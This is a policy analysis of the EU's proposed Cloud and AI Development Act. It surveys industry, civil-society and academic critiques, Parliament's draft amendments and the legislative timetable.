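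The first is a sound argument for building where capacity is too low, but not for having at least one zone in every country where companies are already building. The second is only partly convincing, because CADA does not address who owns or rents the data centres. The Irish figures suggest that job gains would be modest.

The climate argument depends on what a data centre is used for. One that helps balance the electricity grid may save more energy than it uses, but one that generates advertising videos probably does not. Yet Article 13 treats every data centre in a zone as strategic for environmental assessments, regardless of its use. Recital 37 is more qualified than the articles on this point, since it makes the benefits conditional on proper management and a framework that prevents harm to the energy supply and the environment.

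The Commission explains in the recitals why data centres are useful, but it does not compare them with housing, railways or industry. It therefore does not answer the researchers' question of why data centres are more useful than the alternatives.

The researchers' wording slightly overstates how much priority CADA gives. Data centres would receive faster permits, the highest available planning status and a place in grid planning, but no general right to water or electricity ahead of other users. But a project that gets its permits first may also be ready to claim scarce grid capacity first, especially in countries that give connections to the projects most ready to build.

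National and regional governments are better placed than the Commission to make these comparisons, because a site with spare wind power and plenty of water is very different from a dry region with a full grid. Before a government designates a zone, Article 10 could require it to publish which other uses would compete for the same electricity, water and land, and why it prefers a data centre. It could also let a government decline to designate a zone if it finds no site where a data centre is preferable to those other uses.

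## Changing the proposal: what industry, campaigners and lawmakers want

Others are also asking lawmakers to change CADA, and some want the opposite of what the Amsterdam researchers want. Warso and Irion expect the proposal to preserve the status quo in public purchasing, but CCIA's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), a press release from the day of the proposal, warns of a "progressive market shutdown".

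The two sides disagree so sharply partly because they focus on different parts of the market. CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, objects mainly to levels 3 and 4, which the Commission assumes will cover about 10% of public-sector uses. Warso and Irion worry more about the other 90%, where American providers could still compete.

Both predictions depend on a percentage that could change. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) expects the top 10% to grow, because European providers will lobby governments to choose high levels, which give them a protected market. It also points out that the Commission could overrule a government that chose too low a level. But the Commission could also use this power to lower a level, and American companies will lobby too.

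### Discrimination and fragmentation

CCIA complains that the Commission would exclude companies because of where they are headquartered and how they are organised, and wants "verifiable technical security criteria" instead. Its complaint fairly describes levels 3 and 4 but not the whole framework. American companies should be able to reach level 1 and perhaps level 2, although CCIA claims that no international provider could satisfy the framework.

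Commission officials have described their aims in different ways. In April, before the proposal, a senior official said the aim was to make sovereignty measurable, not to exclude companies (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU cloud law faces strong lobbying despite momentum, senior official says*). The official also acknowledged strong lobbying, some of it within the Commission. In June, a senior official who had worked on the package called its launch "Tech Liberation Day!", according to Lawfare. Remarks like that make it easier for opponents to portray CADA as protectionism.

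The second complaint is fragmentation. CCIA expects discrimination "in 27 different ways" because national governments would choose the levels. If France put hospital records at level 3 and Ireland put them at level 2, an American-owned provider might be able to sell the same service in Ireland but not in France. However, national rules already differ. France has its own sovereignty requirements in SecNumCloud, and a provider that meets them gains no automatic recognition elsewhere. CADA would replace such schemes with one set of criteria and recognition valid throughout the EU. This would reduce fragmentation in how providers qualify, even if governments continued to require different levels.

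CCIA also says no major technology-producing country, "including the European Union itself", meets the conditions in Article 18 for admission to level 3. The comparison is unfair on sanctions, because the conditions exempt sanctions that are legitimate under EU law, but CCIA is right that the standard is very demanding.

CCIA's most convincing objection concerns Article 31, which extends the framework to private companies. At first, companies could assess their cloud services voluntarily. The Commission could later impose mandatory requirements on highly critical sectors through a delegated act, a binding measure that supplements a law. Parliament or the Council can normally veto such an act but cannot amend it. CCIA thinks the requirements could eventually reach thousands of banks, energy companies and other private firms, and wants any extension to receive full legislative scrutiny. That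 request is reasonable even for someone who supports the extension, because the extension could affect far more organisations than the public purchasing rules do.

Some companies may also follow the rules even when they don't have to. ICLE cites Recital 66, in which the Commission expects private companies to copy the public sector's requirements. For example, a bank might ask for level 3 simply because its regulator does.

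A study commissioned by CCIA Europe estimates that moving systems and rewriting software would cost governments and companies €115 billion over ten years, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe That Data Sovereignty Requirements Could Cost* (2026). The Commission's maximum estimate for critical public bodies is €86.3 billion, so the figure is not absurd. But it includes spending by companies, which CADA would not initially oblige to move anything. It also comes from a group whose members would lose business if customers left.

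### Dependence on foreign chips and AI models

ICLE makes a more careful case than CCIA. It considers reducing Europe's dependence a legitimate aim, and praises CADA for taking a risk-based approach and for limiting the preference for European technology in tenders. But it objects that no provider of major cloud or AI services can deliver the protection promised at the highest levels.

A European-owned provider would still need foreign chips and software, and perhaps foreign loans and banking services. Sanctions could cut it off from any of these. ICLE adds that a foreign government could detain the provider's travelling employees to put pressure on it. To be completely independent, the provider would have to protect itself against all of this, which would be extremely expensive and, for advanced AI, is currently impossible.

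A Canadian case shows that European ownership does not always protect data. In September 2024 an Ontario court ordered OVHcloud, a French provider, to disclose subscriber data stored in France, the United Kingdom and Australia, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. The court reasoned that OVHcloud had a "virtual presence" in Canada, and gave little weight to a French law that restricts such disclosures. Subscriber data usually identifies customers without including their files, but the same reasoning could apply to more sensitive material.

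OVHcloud's case also shows a gap in the criteria. Generally, only foreign-controlled providers must show that they prevent access by foreign governments, but European-owned providers may also have offices and customers abroad. Lawmakers could apply this requirement to every provider at levels 2 to 4, which would address the Canadian problem and keep the ownership rule.

ICLE's other example concerns AI. It reports that on 12 June 2026 an American export-control directive forced the AI company Anthropic to cut off every user outside the United States from its two most advanced models overnight. A European ministry using those models through a level 4 cloud could still have lost them, because CADA mainly assesses the cloud service and the cut-off happened further up the supply chain.

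This is strong evidence that CADA would leave an important dependence in place, but weaker evidence against the ownership rules, which could still protect the ministry's email and databases from a similar order. The ministry could also keep an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on European servers. Such a model would probably be less capable than the best American ones, but an export ban could not remove a copy the ministry already had. ICLE acknowledges that European laboratories produce capable open-weight models, but argues that second-best may not be good enough for defence or intelligence.

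ICLE would drop the ownership and citizenship tests for providers from allied countries and require stronger technical protection, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds, staff screening and the ability to move between clouds. Only companies from hostile countries would face restrictions because of their origin. ICLE suggests that some allies outside the EU may be more trustworthy than some member states, where adversaries could set up front companies.

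The distinction between allies and adversaries makes sense for espionage, but ICLE's own example weakens it for service interruptions. ICLE expects an American company to resist, litigate and delay if its government orders it to act against an ally. Yet by ICLE's account, Anthropic's foreign users lost access overnight under an order that also covered allies. Customers such as hospitals cannot rely on a lawsuit to prevent an interruption that sudden.

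ICLE proposes making the dependence mutual. If enough of the world's AI ran in European data centres, cutting Europe off would hurt the United States too. This might deter Washington, but it requires far more computing capacity than Europe has. The deterrent would also be weaker if American companies owned the data centres and most of the machines in them, since the US government would have influence over both sides of the dependence.

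Warso and Irion conclude from the EU's dependence on foreign hardware that auditors should examine hardware as well, while ICLE concludes from the same dependence that the EU should stop aiming for insulation.

### Whether European providers can supply the higher levels

Précsényi, in *Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act*, warns that the strict requirements could take effect before there are enough services to meet them. Governments would then be publicly committed to autonomy but unable to enforce their own rules. He thinks lawmakers might respond by arguing until the proposal is abandoned, as happened to the EU's 2017 proposal on electronic privacy and nearly happened to the cloud security certificate.

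Précsényi is an executive at Elastic, a software company incorporated in the Netherlands and listed in New York, so he has a direct interest in how CADA defines foreign control. He fears that auditors might infer such control from foreign investors, revenue or staff, and that successful European companies could then lose access to levels 3 and 4 by expanding abroad. The proposed test is narrower. It requires decisive influence, which foreign customers or a stock exchange listing would not be enough to establish.

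The available evidence suggests that European supply is limited but not absent. European providers still have only about 15% of the market. The Commission's €180 million sovereign cloud tender is spread over six years, according to Raconteur. At €30 million a year, it does little to test whether those providers could take over thousands of critical systems.

The range of services also matters more than total capacity. A ministry that needs virtual machines and storage can already choose between several European companies, but it has fewer options if it needs a managed database, a login system for 50,000 staff and a leading AI model that all work together. Providers also cannot demonstrate compliance, because CADA's recognition procedure and the EU security certificate do not exist yet.

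CADA addresses Précsényi's warning by allowing an authority to buy an unrecognised service if no adequate alternative exists, so a lack of supply should not stop a hospital from working. But every exception reduces the demand meant to persuade European companies to invest. If providers expect most hospitals to get exceptions, they have little reason to build a level 3 service for hospitals.

Précsényi would first reduce regulation and make it easier for European companies to raise capital. Both would help, but if governments wait for supply before creating demand, investors could hold back too. It would be better to phase in the requirements by type of service. Governments could require level 3 early for storage and later for AI, and announce in advance when exceptions for each will become harder to get.

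### Pressure from the United States

American business groups have attacked CADA. In *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce in June, Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) argued that it could push aside trusted American partners, raise costs and make Europe's digital systems less resilient. In July, Heiber (2026) added in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* that keeping American firms out of sensitive cloud work would undermine transatlantic security. The Chamber is a private lobby group and does not speak for the US government.

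The US government's threats have been about EU technology policy more broadly. In July President Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). He was complaining about fines on technology companies. The investigation is under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows the government to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair. A few days earlier, American lawmakers had asked him to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*.

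Those laws are already in force, while CADA is still a draft. But European governments can see from the dispute what might follow if they exclude American companies from valuable contracts. This could make export-dependent countries more cautious in the Council, or it could have the opposite effect, because threats from Washington support the argument for Europe to depend less on American technology.

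### Critics who think CADA is too weak or aimed at the wrong problem

The European Parliamentary Research Service notes in its briefing of 18 November that the groups calling CADA discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU, while several European groups support the proposal. Some European critics dislike it for quite different reasons.

Penfrat (2026), who co-wrote the first commentary on the proposal by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, said in October that CADA represents everything wrong with the EU's approach to digital sovereignty. That puts EDRi further from the Commission than the Amsterdam researchers, who accept much of the framework and want to amend it.

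Before the Commission published the text, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 argued in *EU: Europe's cloud problem is not capacity, it's control* that Europe already competes fairly well in data centres. In its view, the serious dependence is on the databases, login systems and other software that the American companies supply on top of them. Building more data centres, it argued, would therefore mostly give those companies more space to use.

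ARTICLE 19 made seven recommendations, and a comparison with the proposal shows how much of its advice the Commission followed:

| Recommendation before June 2026 | What the proposal contains |
|---|---|
| Check how fully existing data centres are used before funding more | Monitoring of capacity and demand, but not as a condition for expansion |
| Make providers publish capacity and prices, and ban speculative reservations | Fair access to resources in acceleration zones, but no general ban |
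| Create a public marketplace for basic cloud services | A federation through which public bodies share their own capacity |
| Fund open source alternatives to the main cloud services | Support for European cloud stacks, without a budget of its own |
| Let public buyers give more weight to resilience, rights and exit | Points for European added value in innovative purchases |
| Require essential services to assess dependence and avoid relying on one provider | Assessments for listed public activities; voluntary for private companies |
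| Assess whether a cloud contract fits an institution's public mission | No such duty |

The Commission adopted parts of several ideas but made few of them binding. The ideas would not all work equally well. ARTICLE 19 modelled its marketplace on the EU's energy market, where customers can change supplier because electricity is the same whoever sells it. This would work for basic storage, which differs little between providers, but not for a database that a city's programs have used for ten years, which is where the group says lock-in is worst.

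ARTICLE 19's recommendation on dependence is more useful because it addresses lock-in, which CADA largely ignores. It would require public and private providers of essential services to map their dependence on suppliers and maintain a way to leave them.

European cloud companies are divided over the proposal too. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, warned on 1 July that CADA would increase dependence on American technology because most independent European providers could not meet its sovereignty conditions (Lauwereys, 2026, *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*). ICLE reports that CISPE also called European-branded services that rely on American cloud companies "sovereignty washing".

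The same rules can be too strict for small providers and too lenient for hyperscalers. If an audit and the related legal work cost €500,000, that would be 10% of the annual revenue of a provider with sales of €5 million, and almost nothing for Amazon. A hyperscaler could therefore pass level 2 while a small European competitor that is far less exposed to American law could not afford to apply. CISPE's members would benefit from easier conditions for themselves and harder ones for their rivals. Still, lawmakers could help small companies without weakening the criteria, for example by subsidising their first audit.

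According to Lauwereys, the Commission replied that sovereignty depends on whether the technology in the service was designed, developed and made in Europe, not on the provider's nationality. This criterion fits the extra points for European technology in tenders better than it fits the assurance levels.

### Supporters who want adjustments

Bitkom takes a position between CCIA and the researchers. It welcomes CADA and accepts the four levels. It wants openness to trusted partners, a level for each use that reflects how sensitive the use is, and objective, transparent and verifiable criteria.

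Few people would disagree with these principles, but deciding which countries count as "trusted" is difficult. If the EU admitted Japan and Switzerland to level 3, it could satisfy Bitkom without changing the position of the large American providers. If it also admitted the United States, the ban on foreign control at that level would lose most of its practical effect.

The cybersecurity industry also sees opportunities in the law. Eurosmart, an association of European security companies, welcomes it in the position paper *Making CADA Deliver* (2026) as an important step that would complement the planned EU security certificate. Its members could expect more work if thousands of services needed certificates and audits.

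The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society and advises the EU institutions, is still drafting its opinion and is consulting a group of youth organisations. Parliament and the Council do not have to follow the opinion, but it could draw attention to employment, which has played a small part in the debate so far.

### What Parliament's draft would change

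Parliament supported the proposal's general aim before it saw the text. In January 2026 it adopted a resolution calling for a comprehensive industrial policy to reduce dependence on foreign digital technology, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026). The resolution did not bind the Commission or settle how far to exclude foreign providers.

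Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, wants simpler rules and better conditions for business alongside digital sovereignty, according to Euronews' *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* (2026). Nicola Zingaretti, the shadow rapporteur who negotiates for the Socialists and Democrats, promised to work for innovation "that serves people and Europe", according to Magenta's *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing* (July 2026). By 11 November, lawmakers were calling for a law that would both increase control over essential technologies and help European companies compete globally, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026).

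Two co-rapporteurs have written a draft report, the amendments from which Parliament's negotiations start. Its reference number begins with "CJ", which Parliament uses when committees share responsibility for a proposal. *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026) describes the main changes. Cattan strongly favours them, so his account is more reliable on what the draft contains than on how well it would work.

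The clearest change is to how the new advice centres would promote AI. Article 5 of the proposal would have them follow the "AI first" principle. Amendment 80 would let them promote AI only where it is "demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate" to the user's needs. If the invented city asked for help with its benefits system, the centre would have to consider whether ordinary software would work equally well.

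The principle would remain in Article 7, which covers national strategies, although the rapporteurs removed it from the matching recital. Governments would have to weigh it against their climate plans and the electricity and water available. This would address some of the researchers' environmental concerns, but not their concerns about employment.

For data centres, the rapporteurs want "participation before designation", so residents could comment before a government creates an acceleration zone. They also want benefits for the communities that host data centres, more information on environmental effects, and effective access to land and infrastructure for European companies. That access could help with the researchers' objection that American companies might take most of the new capacity.

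Public opinion seems to favour such conditions. Cattan cites a YouGov poll in seven European countries, in which 74% to 87% of respondents wanted local communities to have a vote on data centres, and 60% to 80% wanted limits on large technology companies owning them. The campaign group People vs Big Tech commissioned the poll, and people may answer differently when a particular project offers their town tax revenue. Even so, the rapporteurs' changes are milder than what most respondents wanted, because they would let communities take part in a consultation but not vote on the result.

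The open source changes would require public authorities to justify choosing proprietary software, and the Commission to help maintain essential open source programs. The first change is close to what Warso and Irion, CNLL and SUSE want, but a purchasing rule would not secure maintenance on its own.

Cattan gives fewer details about the sovereignty framework. He writes that the draft would make risk assessments more consistent, close loopholes and strengthen audits without putting European firms at a disadvantage. It would also bring the rules for private companies closer to those for public bodies. More consistent assessments could reduce the fragmentation that CCIA complains about, but CCIA opposes extending obligations to private companies.

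### The Council and the timetable

The Council, which represents national governments, has produced two sets of amendments under the Irish presidency. Cattan says they are not yet public. He suggests that the Council is moving away from the conditions in Parliament's draft, and urges members of Parliament to stay united against this. Without the Council's texts, there is no good way to judge whether he is right.

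Ireland's presidency ends on 31 December, and Lithuania then takes over the negotiations. In Parliament, other members can propose amendments to the draft before the committees and then the full Parliament take a position. The Council must also agree on a position, after which negotiators from both institutions try to settle on a common text. The Commission expects governments to complete their first risk assessments in 2029, a year after CADA enters into force, which implies that it expects the law to be in place around 2028.

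### The researchers' demands in Parliament's draft

The draft comes closest to the researchers' demands on open source and data centres, where its changes mostly apply to companies regardless of who owns them. CNLL, SUSE and several campaign groups had asked for similar changes, so the rapporteurs did not necessarily take these ideas from the researchers. Progress is much harder to see on the assurance levels and purchasing rules, which are the subject of Warso and Irion's report.

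Encouraging more harmonisation could even work against them. If Parliament does so without stating that buyers may ask for more than level 1, it could strengthen the argument that CADA sets a ceiling.

The table covers only Parliament's draft, because the Council's amendments are not public. "None reported" means Cattan mentions no specific change, but the draft may still contain one, since he does not list the loopholes it would close.

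| What the researchers want | Change in Parliament's draft |
|---|---|
| Remove the public order threshold or define it broadly | None reported; risk assessments would become more consistent |
| Assess critical hardware and its supply chains | None reported |
| Require a public body's permission before a provider trains AI on its data | None reported |
| Consult the public and publish an assessment before recognising a third country | None reported |
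| Give supervision to an independent board of national authorities | None reported; audits would become stronger |
| Let buyers require higher levels for activities unrelated to public order | None reported; more harmonisation could make this harder |
| Buy from several suppliers by default | None reported |
| Make "open source first" binding | Largely adopted: authorities must justify choosing proprietary software |
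| Protect rights, jobs and the environment when promoting AI | Partly adopted: AI must suit the user's needs, and national strategies must consider energy and water |
| Protect local communities and the environment from data centre expansion | Largely adopted: earlier participation, more transparency and shared benefits |
| Ensure that new data centres increase European autonomy | Partly adopted: European companies get effective access to land and infrastructure |
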